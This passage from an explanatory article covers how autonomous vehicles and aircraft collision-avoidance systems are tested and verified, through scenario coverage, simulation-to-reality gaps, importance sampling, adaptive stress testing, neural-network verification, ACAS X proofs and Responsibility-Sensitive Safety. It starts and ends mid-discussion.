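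Hauer and colleagues calculate how much data a developer needs to find a type of a given rarity. In most of their examples, the developer needs about 46,000 encounters to have a 99% chance of seeing every type at least once, including an unknown one that makes up one in 10,000 encounters. If the unknown type is ten times rarer, the developer needs roughly half a million. If no new type turns up in that many encounters, Hauer and colleagues would treat the list as complete down to that level of rarity. Rarer types could still matter together, because a thousand types that each made up one in a million encounters would account for one in every thousand encounters.

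Both methods assume that encounters are independent, like draws from the urn, but real driving is more repetitive. A car that passes the same bus stop every morning will soon have seen most of the unusual events there at least twice, so fewer types will appear exactly once. The estimate will then be too low for the rest of the city.

The methods also assume that future encounters will come from the same mixture as past ones, and a new city breaks that assumption. Suppose the developer recorded the 10,000 encounters in a city without trams, then moves the cars to one where 3% of encounters involve a tram. The chance of a new type is now at least 3%, more than seven times the estimate, and the developer could not have learned this from the old record. As Hauer and colleagues put it, collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what is common in the mountains. The developer needs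 a separate estimate based on encounters in the new city. A software update can cause a smaller version of the same problem, since a car that changes lanes less often will get into different situations.

The result also depends on what counts as a type. Almost nothing will be new if the types are as broad as "following a car", but almost everything will be if they include the colour of every vehicle. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) demonstrate this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They divided 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then used the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement to divide the same recordings into 78 states. With an even finer division, they estimated that about 95% of real use would fall into states with fewer than five examples. Their data also shows how easily the independence assumption fails, because the recordings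 came from only two people and each one overlapped the next by half.

### Why coverage is not a probability of safety

Coverage measures what the tests included, so the tests could reach 100% coverage even if the car failed every one. Even if the car passes, the developer still needs to know how often it would fail across all the variations of each scenario, and how much harm a failure would cause.

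Two cars with the same coverage can differ greatly in safety. Pal and colleagues express a system's overall accuracy as an average of its accuracy in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose two cars each fail in one of every 100,000 familiar encounters, and 0.4% of encounters are unfamiliar. The first car fails in half of the unfamiliar encounters, so its overall failure rate is about one in 500. The second usually recognises that something is wrong and stops safely, so it fails in only one of every 1,000 unfamiliar encounters, and its overall failure rate is about one in 72,000.

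A combined score can also hide a serious gap. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) rates methods of generating scenarios on six aspects of coverage, including road types and the presence of vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. Each aspect scores between 0.1 and 1 and has equal weight. A method with full marks on five aspects and the minimum for vulnerable road users would still score 85%.

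Weighting each type of scenario can make coverage more useful. An exposure weight reflects how often the type occurs, and a severity weight reflects how much harm a failure could cause. A developer can set exposure weights by comparing the mix of conditions in the tests with the mix on real roads. Pal and colleagues account for both exposure and severity by multiplying the probability of each poorly covered state by a weight for its consequences.

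The following invented example has three types of scenario, two of which the developer has tested.

| Scenario type | Share of encounters | Severity weight | Exposure × severity | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 90% | 1 | 0.90 | Yes |
| A car cuts in | 9.9% | 10 | 0.99 | Yes |
| A child runs out from behind a school bus | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 | No |

Counting scenario types gives 67% coverage. Weighting them by exposure alone raises this to 99.9%, which makes the missing scenario look trivial. Weighting them by both exposure and severity gives 65% (1.89 ÷ 2.89), which shows that the developer should cover the child scenario next.

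The weights involve judgement too. If the developer had given the child scenario a severity weight of 100 instead of 1,000, coverage would be 95%. Exposure is hardest to measure for the rarest events, since a type that makes up 0.1% of encounters will appear only about ten times in 10,000 encounters. Scenarios that nobody has listed get no weight, so the developer should report the estimate of unseen types alongside the weighted figure.

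## Testing in simulation, on the track and on the road

Developers usually test a driverless car in a simulator first, then on a closed track and finally on public roads, the order described in *Mind the Gap!* (2021). A simulator can repeat a crash a thousand times without hurting anyone, but every part of it is a model that may be wrong. On a track, developers can test real brakes and cameras on real surfaces and in real weather, but they have to stage the traffic. Public roads have real traffic, but developers can't choose what happens there and mustn't provoke anything dangerous.

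Some tests mix the settings. The EU's 2022 regulation on automated driving defines the main kinds. In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the driving software runs on an ordinary computer inside a virtual world. *Hardware-in-the-loop* testing adds the final hardware of one part of the vehicle, such as the brake controller. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car responds to a partly virtual world. The regulation also separates closed-loop tests, in which the virtual surroundings respond to what the car does, from open-loop tests, in which they don't. A recording of a school bus is enough for an open-loop check of whether the software recognises a stop arm, but it can't show what the driver behind would have done if the car had braked sooner.

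Simulation can help engineers choose which tests to run on the track. *LGSVL Simulator* (2020) describes an early example. The simulator's developers worked with the University of California, Berkeley to run thousands of scenarios in a digital copy of the GoMentum Station test site, then ran several representative ones on the real track. They concluded that the simulator was good at identifying tests worth running there. Engineers also use track measurements to correct a simulator's model of the brakes, and road recordings to add new scenarios.

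*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) warns that passing the most critical test generally doesn't mean an automated driving system will pass the easier ones, although engineers who test hardware often make that assumption. A car might stop correctly for a school bus 60 metres away and yet, at 100 metres, decide that it has time to get past. Running only the hardest version of each scenario to save track time could therefore miss such failures.

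### One school bus in three settings

Testers could run the concrete school-bus scenario in simulation, on the track and on the road. The bus's signal would start when the car is 80 metres away and doing 35 mph. Testers would measure how soon and how hard the car brakes, how far from the bus it stops and whether it moves again too early.

A *test oracle* is the rule or judge that decides whether the behaviour in a test was acceptable. Here, the oracle compares each measurement with its limit in the requirements, such as the 10-metre gap in front of the bus, and passes the car only if it meets every limit.

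| | Simulator | Test track | Public road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other road users | Software | Test drivers and dummies | Whoever is there |
| Number of runs | Thousands, with varied speeds and timings | Perhaps a few dozen | However many similar encounters occur |
| Evidence that the signal was on | The simulator's own settings | A recorder wired to the bus's lights | Video, checked by people |
| Main use of the result | Finding which combinations cause failures | Checking real sensors, tyres and brakes | Finding behaviour that nobody scripted |

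The oracle is hardest to build for the road. If the car's software failed to recognise the bus's signal, an automatic oracle that relied on the same software would log a parked bus and pass the car for driving past it. Testers therefore need evidence from outside the driving software, usually from people watching the video. Testers also have to look for more than crashes, since an oracle that counted only crashes would have passed the Waymo car in Austin.

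### When simulation and reality disagree

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) measured how often simulated tests give the wrong result. They drove a small car with a camera and a depth sensor around indoor tracks and repeated the scenarios in simulation. They also tried two setups that combined the real car with simulation. In one, the car received only simulated sensor data. In the other, which they call mixed reality, it received its own sensor data with virtual objects added.

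The researchers tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system was a neural network that converted camera images directly into steering and throttle commands. The modular system used the depth sensor to detect obstacles and separate software to plan and follow a path. In the hardest scenario, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The oracle marked a run as failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The researchers also measured how much of the track the car completed and how far its path differed from the real one.

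| Failed runs | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator raised a false alarm about the end-to-end system near the bend, which could have sent engineers looking for a fault that the real car didn't have. It also gave false confidence in the modular system near the bend and in the end-to-end system in the unfamiliar room.

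To find the cause of the modular system's failures, the researchers gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs, both in simulation and in reality. The failures had therefore come from perception errors, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden. The simulator also modelled the car's movement badly in places, for example by making left turns about 45% tighter than they really were, but this affected the verdicts less than perception did.

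Some of these counts are small enough for chance to matter. If the modular system had been equally likely to fail in simulation and in reality, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur in about one in 13 experiments. For the end-to-end system near the bend, the corresponding figure is about one in 126. The obstacles also stood still, so the experiment doesn't show how often simulation gives the wrong result for a full-size car in traffic.

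A later experiment also suggests that perception contributes to the gap between simulated and real driving. In *Cam2Sim* (2026), a driving system completed none of its three runs of a scenario with an ordinary simulator's camera images. With images reconstructed from real data, it completed all three and followed a path closer to the one it had taken in reality.

It is less clear how often such improvements change a test's verdict. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies, 179 of which tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. They sorted measurements of the gap into four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 studies used measurements from more than one family, and three used all four. A more realistic image may leave the car's behaviour unchanged,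 while a small timing error can reverse the verdict when the car is near its braking limit. The researchers therefore recommend paired tests to show how often simulation and reality disagree, and in which direction.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

Physical tests are slow and expensive, so some engineers want simulation to replace them. *Experimental Correlation of Virtual and Physical Testing for Regulatory ADAS Features* (2026), for example, aims for fully virtual approval of driver-assistance features. The developer first has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the decision it will support.

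The basic method is to run the same test on the track and in the simulator and compare the measurements that affect whether the car passes. Suppose the school bus's signal starts when the car is 60 metres away. In the simulator, the car travels 8 metres before it brakes and 41 metres while braking, so it stops 11 metres from the bus and passes. The simulator in the indoor experiment underestimated braking distance by about 12%. If this simulator did the same, the real car would stop less than 6 metres from the bus and fail.

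The developer should therefore decide in advance how large a difference is tolerable. If track tests show the simulated stopping point can be wrong by 2 metres, a simulated stop at 11 metres could be a pass or a fail. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest leaving such verdicts unresolved, and developers can use the unresolved cases to choose the next physical tests. In the original 80-metre version, the car stops about 31 metres from the bus, so a 2-metre error wouldn't change the verdict.

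These comparisons apply only to conditions similar to those tested, so tests on dry asphalt at up to 45 mph provide little evidence about snow. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares simplified vehicle models with a detailed one and with real driving, and concludes that the detail required depends on how demanding the scenario is for the car. A simple model may be good enough for a gentle stop behind a bus but not for an emergency swerve, because vehicles are hardest to model near the limits of their grip.

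The EU regulation requires manufacturers to list the scenarios they used to validate a simulator and the limits of each parameter. They must also justify the difference they tolerate between simulated and real results, and keep every version of the simulator that produced data for certification. If a simulation includes random elements, they must be able to replay a run exactly. The assessment then defines the "envelope" in which the simulator can support the vehicle's approval.

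One clause requires enough validation scenarios to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way *outside* the range they cover, which is more than testing can deliver. A developer could reasonably extrapolate from 40 mph to 45 mph, but no number of stops on dry roads would justify trusting a simulated stop on ice.

The first international scheme for qualifying whole simulators is ISO/PAS 34506:2026, which the International Organization for Standardization published on 7 October 2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* lists its three levels:

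- **Performance** concerns the simulator's results. For the school bus, an assessor could compare simulated stops with stops on the track.
- **Development** concerns how the team built the simulator. An assessor could ask how engineers check a change to the brake model before anyone relies on it.
- **Usage** concerns how people use the simulator. An assessor could ask whether testers stayed within the speeds and weather for which they had evidence.

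A simulator could do well on one level and badly on another. Even an accurate simulator gives poor evidence about driving in snow if testers have checked it only in dry conditions.

According to ISO (2026), the scheme covers open-loop and closed-loop environments, but not individual models of sensors or vehicle dynamics, or the driving system under test. Assessing the whole environment makes sense because errors can arise when the models interact. A good camera model and a good brake model can still give a wrong result if the images arrive too late. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) raises the problem that existing credibility frameworks rely largely on what developers report about themselves. Independent checks are especially hard when an outside supplier built the model and won't share its test data.

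The scheme grew out of research for Transport Canada. *Investigating approaches for qualifying virtual testing platforms for automated vehicle certification* describes how Anctil, Khastgir and colleagues checked their approach against physical tests on the department's track. Anctil and Khastgir later led work on the standard. The standard is too new for anyone to know whether qualified simulators predict real results better than others. Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to it, wants it extended to cover the latest simulation methods. It can already support evidence submitted under the new UN rules, which, UN News reported, require credible test environments. A June 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

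### The cost of rare failures

Estimating the probability of a rare failure takes many runs, even in a perfect simulator. The simplest method, often called Monte Carlo simulation, draws scenarios at random according to how often they occur on the road and estimates this probability as the fraction of runs that fail.

If the true probability is P and there are N runs, the expected number of failures is N × P. When failures are rare, chance typically moves the count up or down by about the square root of that number. Dividing by the expected count gives the relative error:

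relative error ≈ √(N × P) ÷ (N × P) = 1 ÷ √(N × P)

For a relative error of 10%, N × P has to be 100, so the tester needs about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, that takes about 100 million runs.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), 2,000 random runs of a commercial truck's planning software took just over 26 hours, or 47 seconds each. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years. Using more machines would shorten the time, but the computing would still cost about $1.6 million at the researchers' rate of $1.20 an hour.

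None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision. At 95% confidence, this rules out only collision rates above about one in 670 runs (3 ÷ 2,000).

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by testing dangerous cases more often than they occur, then correcting for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of scenario x on the road and g(x) its probability in the tests. Let I(x) equal 1 if the car fails in that scenario and 0 if it doesn't. The overall failure probability is the sum of f(x) × I(x) over all scenarios. Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) leaves the total unchanged:

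P = sum of f(x) × I(x) = sum of g(x) × [f(x) ÷ g(x)] × I(x)

The second form is an average over scenarios drawn from the tests, with each failure weighted by f(x) ÷ g(x). The tester adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of runs. A scenario that is ten times as common in the tests as on the road has a weight of one-tenth. The method works only if g(x) is above zero wherever the car might fail.

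Suppose that low sun behind a school bus's lights affects one encounter in 10,000, and that the car wrongly drives on in 1% of those encounters. If it never fails otherwise, it fails in one encounter in a million. A tester puts low sun into half of 20,000 runs, which makes it 5,000 times as common as on the road. About 100 of the 10,000 low-sun runs end in failure, and each has a weight of 1/5,000:

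100 × (1 ÷ 5,000) ÷ 20,000 = 1 ÷ 1,000,000

This is the correct rate, and because the tester saw about 100 failures, the relative error is about 10%. Random sampling would have needed 100 million runs for the same precision.

The saving depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Suppose the car also fails in one in a million encounters without low sun, perhaps because of mud on the bus's lights. The true failure rate is then about two in a million. The 10,000 runs without low sun have a 1% chance of including the second kind of failure. In 99 cases out of 100, the tester will report half the true rate and believe the estimate is accurate to within about 10%.

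The estimate is even further off in the remaining case, where a failure occurs without low sun. Such encounters are half as common in the tests as on the road, so a single failure among them has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 101 in a million, some 50 times the true rate. Estimates from many repetitions of the tests would average to the true rate, but a developer usually has only one estimate.

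*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) addresses a related problem, in which a system has two separate ways to fail and the sampling method wastes runs on unlikely cases between them. The researchers used a normalizing flow, a learned, reversible mapping between simple random numbers and realistic disturbances. They sampled the simple numbers, where both kinds of failure were easier to reach, and converted the samples into disturbances for the simulator. In tests that included a simulated racing car and a system that stops aircraft from hitting the ground, this worked better than choosing the disturbances directly.

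*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimate with a stated accuracy and confidence level after a limited number of runs. This makes the remaining error clearer and helps a tester decide when to stop, but the estimate still relies on assumed probabilities for the disturbances.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which applies the idea to ships, describes an influential early use in aviation. Lee and colleagues tested a prototype collision-avoidance system by searching for the most likely flight paths that end in a mid-air collision. They could treat the system as a black box because the method doesn't require knowledge of how the software works.

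The search uses a second program, called the adversary. At each step of a simulated drive, the adversary adds a disturbance, such as a small error in where the car believes another vehicle to be. The simulator works out what happens next and reports any collision. The adversary learns by trial and error which disturbances earn the highest reward. In Warner and colleagues' version, the reward has three parts:

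- At each step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
- If the drive ends in a collision, it pays no final penalty.
- If the drive ends safely, it pays a fixed penalty plus an amount that grows with the closest distance between the vehicles.

The rewards use logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Among drives that end in collisions, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely. The distance penalty helps early in the search, before the adversary has caused a collision, because it is smaller for near misses than for wide ones.

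Suppose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Apart from a constant, the penalty for an error is its square divided by two. A single 3-metre error has a penalty of 4.5, while three 1-metre errors have a total penalty of 1.5. If either would cause a collision, the adversary will select the three small errors, which are about 20 times as likely.

Warner and colleagues, from Stanford University and the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, tried this on a commercial truck planner. In their scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's highway lane while disturbances distort the truck's estimate of its position. Earlier work had mostly used simple academic driving models, which are much easier to make fail. One such model collided in 40% of random runs, while the commercial planner collided in none.

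After 1,000 training runs, the adversary caused a collision in about 95% of 300 test runs. It caused one in every run when the researchers moved the cut-in point 5 metres in either direction. But many of its collisions followed similar patterns, and they required quite unlikely errors. The fixed penalty for ending a run safely may partly explain this. In trials, a smaller penalty led to more likely disturbances but fewer collisions.

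The researchers also trained a diffusion model, the kind of program often used to generate images, to produce sequences of position errors. After each round, they kept the 30% of sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrained the model on them. The model caused only nine collisions in 300 test runs, but they were more varied and far more likely than the adversary's. In four of the nine, the truck would at some point have had to brake harder than it could to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner, which gives engineers something specific to fix.

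The 95% measures how well the adversary learned to cause collisions. None of these percentages estimates how often the truck would crash on the road. Warner and colleagues discuss both methods under the heading of importance sampling, but estimating a failure rate would also require the weights described earlier and enough samples of every important kind of failure.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, explain why a method that finds more faults doesn't necessarily remove more risk. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Ten such faults together cause one failure every 500 years. A single "five-year bug" causes failures 100 times as often, so fixing it improves safety much more than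 fixing the other ten.

Zhao and colleagues define the failure rate as the probability that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from those it will meet in operation. Testers can't calculate this rate from a search for dangerous scenarios unless they also have information about how often each one occurs. Whether searching or random driving improves safety faster depends on how common the faults are and how well testers can guess where they lie. Developers need to search for faults while they can still fix them, and to estimate the remaining failure rate separately.

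### How tests can mislead

A developer can tune the software to the tests without meaning to. Suppose a team tries 20 versions on the same 1,000 scenarios, and each version would pass 95% of such scenarios in the long run. If failures occur at random, the best version will score about 96.3% by luck alone. The team would think it had removed a quarter of the failures when it had removed none. Testing on new scenarios would reveal the mistake, which is why Project Bluebird keeps its examination exercises separate from its training exercises.

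An engineer who adjusts a simulator's brake model until it matches 30 track stops can't then use those stops to show that the model is accurate. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from any data used to train or calibrate either the driving system or the simulator.

Simulated road users who behave unrealistically can also distort a result. Suppose a tester replays a recording in which a human driver went past a school bus. The automated car correctly stops for the bus, but the recorded vehicle behind keeps its original speed and hits it. The simulator records a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided. Conversely, simulated drivers who always give way hide mistakes that would cause crashes in real traffic.

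Fifty of the 235 studies in the review concerned the realism of traffic, though only 12 concerned pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Traffic models trained on recordings can be convincing until the automated car does something that the recorded drivers never did. Track tests can also fail to reproduce how people react to the car. One test in the EU regulation has a pedestrian dummy come out from behind an obstruction in a parking facility at 5 km/h, whereas a real child might run out, see the car and turn back.

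A wrong probability model can spoil an estimate even when the simulated car behaves exactly as it would on the road. In the importance-sampling example, the tester assumed that low sun affects one encounter in 10,000. If the true figure is one in 1,000, the car will fail ten times as often as the tester calculated. More runs would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it. If the tester isn't sure of the figure, it is better to report a range. If low sun affects between one encounter in 20,000 and one in 5,000, the failure rate is between 0.5 and 2 in a million.

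The truck experiment also relied on a simplified probability model. Real sensor errors are complicated and expensive to measure, so Warner and colleagues used bell curves that widen with distance. They treated these as an upper limit on error that a sensor would have to meet, and argued that a truck with a better sensor should be at least as safe as the simulated one. This is reasonable for the size of the errors, but the model also treats the error at each step as independent of the last. A misaligned camera could shift another vehicle's apparent position in the same direction for several seconds. If it caused an error of one standard deviation for ten steps in a row, the model would underestimate the likelihood of that sequence by a factor of about 90, which would make the adversary less likely to try it.

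## Proving properties of decisions and checking them during operation

Even well-chosen tests cover only a sample of the situations a machine may face. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof, which can cover every case in a model, including cases nobody thought to test. The conclusion applies to the real machine only as far as the model describes it correctly.

### Searching every path through a decision rule

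In *model checking*, a program starts from a model's initial state, follows every possible change and looks for a forbidden event. Suppose a developer models a car waiting opposite a school bus. The bus's signal is on or off, the cameras' view is clear or blocked, the remote assistant has answered "yes", "no" or not at all, and the car is waiting or moving. That makes 24 combinations. The car may set off if its cameras can see that the signal is off, or if the assistant answers "no". The forbidden event is setting off while the signal is on.

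The checker finds a two-step path to a violation, in which the assistant wrongly answers "no" and the car sets off. If the developer stops the assistant's answer from releasing the car, the checker can follow every remaining path without finding a violation, which proves the rule safe in the model. But the model assumes that the cameras never mistake lit lamps for dark ones, and mud on the lamps could make that assumption false.

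*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) applies model checking to a robot that patrols a nuclear store. A small controller slows the robot when radiation passes one threshold and halts it to await retrieval when radiation passes a higher one. One tool searches the model for forbidden behaviour. Another calculates the probability of different outcomes, using a model that specifies how likely each change of state is. A proof could establish that the robot always halts above the higher threshold, but the designers still have to decide whether it should halt where radiation is high.

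### Bounding what a neural network can output

A verifier calculates limits on a neural network's output for a whole range of inputs at once, because the network has no list of rules to search and too many possible inputs to test one by one.

Suppose a tiny network sets the strength of a car's steering correction. Its input, x, is the car's offset from the middle of the lane, between −1 and 1 metre. One unit computes the larger of 0 and x, another computes the larger of 0 and −x, and the output is their sum. The developer wants to prove that the output stays below 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate limits gives a maximum of 2, which is too high to prove this.

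The two units can't both reach 1, however, because x can't be positive and negative at once. The verifier therefore splits the range at zero. In each half, one unit is always 0 and the other is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

Large networks need many such splits, and each one can double the number of cases. An early solver, *Reluplex* (2017), proved properties of prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Each network had about 13,000 parameters (*Automated Repair of Neural Networks*, 2022). Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams entered in 2025, and the organisers set 25 groups of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

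Eleven teams entered in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines splitting with sloping limits, which are tighter than the fixed ones in the steering example. The problems included:

| Network | Size | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
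| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million parameters | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change |
| Vision transformers, a newer design | 2 or 3 layers | The label stays the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range |

The largest network in the competition has about 10,000 times as many parameters as the 2017 networks, but the tools did not necessarily settle every question about it. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the transformer problems. It kept those networks small because transformers are hard to verify, and the small networks label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

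The properties are also narrow. The traffic-sign problems concern three images for each of three networks, with five sizes of change to each image. A proof for one image of a stop sign doesn't cover a different stop sign, or the same sign behind a branch. Nobody can write a formula that covers every picture of a stop sign, so a verifier can't prove that a network recognises them all.

Verifiers can also be wrong. In the competition, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. Some disputes come from rounding, because many proofs assume exact arithmetic while computers store a limited number of digits. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small margin, so the organisers could in principle have counted both a proof and its refutation as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the limits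 exactly. If the resulting output misses its limits by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. Different software can also give different results for cases very close to a limit.

### Proving aircraft collision avoidance

Collision avoidance suits formal verification because the requirement is clear. ACAS X, developed by the FAA, tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It must prevent a "near mid-air collision", in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Its designers used an optimisation program to produce a large table of scores for the possible instructions, and ACAS X generally gives the instruction with the best score.

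*Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic model checking to ACAS X. It used the same kind of simplified model as the designers, so it shared many of their assumptions. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues built a separate model of how the aircraft move. They worked out "safe regions", the positions and speeds from which following a given instruction will always prevent a near collision, and proved them correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

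The reasoning behind a safe region is simple in a head-on encounter. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height and closing at 1,000 feet per second. ACAS X instructs one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. At that minimum, the aircraft reaches the required speed in 3.1 seconds, after gaining 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to reach a total gain of 100 feet. The instruction must come while the aircraft are at least 6,100 feet apart. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the distance rises to about 11,100 feet. The proof covers every combination of speed and height in the model, and every pilot who climbs harder than the minimum.

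The researchers then compared the safe regions with the instruction at each of the table's 648.6 billion points. They counted a counterexample wherever the instruction failed the safety condition and another would have passed. Assuming the pilot took three seconds to react, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of the points. Some of the other 97.7% were also unsafe, because no available instruction met the condition there.

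In one counterexample, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards another that is 1,200 feet higher and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. If both continued, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. Instead, ACAS X issues a "do not climb" advisory, the pilot levels off, and 22 seconds later the other aircraft passes within 67 feet. The researchers traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the designers began improving them.

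Many of the other counterexamples were less serious. ACAS X often waits before giving a disruptive instruction and corrects itself later, but the first proof treated each instruction as final. A follow-up paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), allowed for one later correction. This cut the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

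The proof covers only the safe regions. The researchers call the comparison with the table a thorough test, because ACAS X interpolates between the table's points and they did not check the interpolated values. They also assumed perfect sensing and another aircraft that flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, relaxed the straight-line assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. They proved that, from certain positions, one pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the other aircraft's acceleration stays within a limit, but ACAS X still has to choose that manoeuvre.

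A safe region doesn't depend on a particular version of the table, so engineers can check each new version against the same proof. They can also reuse parts of the proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) transfers the safety result from one form of the safe-region formula to another that is easier to compute.

### Safe answers and unsafe flights

ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, gives instructions to turn. Its table was too large for some onboard computers, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate it in a thousandth of the space. *Reluplex* examined these networks. One property it checked was that the system commands a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

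That property concerns a single answer, but a collision depends on a series of answers and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They started from every possible near collision and worked backwards, one second at a time, to see whether the aircraft could have got there from a safe distance. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks.

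The analysis usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounter without the rounding still produced a collision. The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance and another aircraft flying straight, so sensor errors, delayed responses and the other aircraft's manoeuvres could not have caused the collisions. In one case the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the system turned it back.

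Random simulation rarely found these failures. In level flight, each batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft were also converging vertically, most batches contained none.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 590 to 710 knots). The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But most drones cannot fly at those speeds, and Bak and Tran found another collision at 964 feet per second. A developer who relied on the proof would have to restrict the operating domain to speeds that few customers could use.

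Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to use checks on a neural network's individual decisions to help prove that a whole journey is safe. They start with an *envelope*, a set of permitted actions for each situation, and prove that a machine that stays within it is safe for an unlimited time. A cruise control's envelope, for example, always permits full braking but permits acceleration only when the gap to the vehicle ahead is large enough. They then check that the network chooses a permitted action in every situation the proof covers. For vertical collision avoidance, they proved some scenarios safe for an unlimited time and mapped all the unsafe regions in others. Developers can use this map to retrain the network or to decide where a fallback should take over.

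### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's mathematical model of a driver's duty of care, provides an envelope of this kind for cars. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is poor and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing another.

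The first rule requires a safe following distance. The car behind must be able to stop in time even if the car in front brakes hard and the car behind accelerates until it responds:

safe distance = vᵣt + ½at² + (vᵣ + at)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, t is the response time, a is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest braking expected from the front car. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

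Suppose that both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared and will brake at 4 or more, and the front car will brake at no more than 8:

(20 × 0.5) + (½ × 2 × 0.5²) + (21² ÷ 8) − (20² ÷ 16) = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes uses induction, which means showing that if the cars are safe at one moment, they are still safe at the next. The rear car starts at a safe distance. If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must respond within half a second and brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula guarantees that it can't hit the front car in the meantime. The same reasoning then applies again from that point, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

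#### Assumptions about other drivers

If the front car brakes harder than expected, the guarantee no longer holds. The safe distance changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
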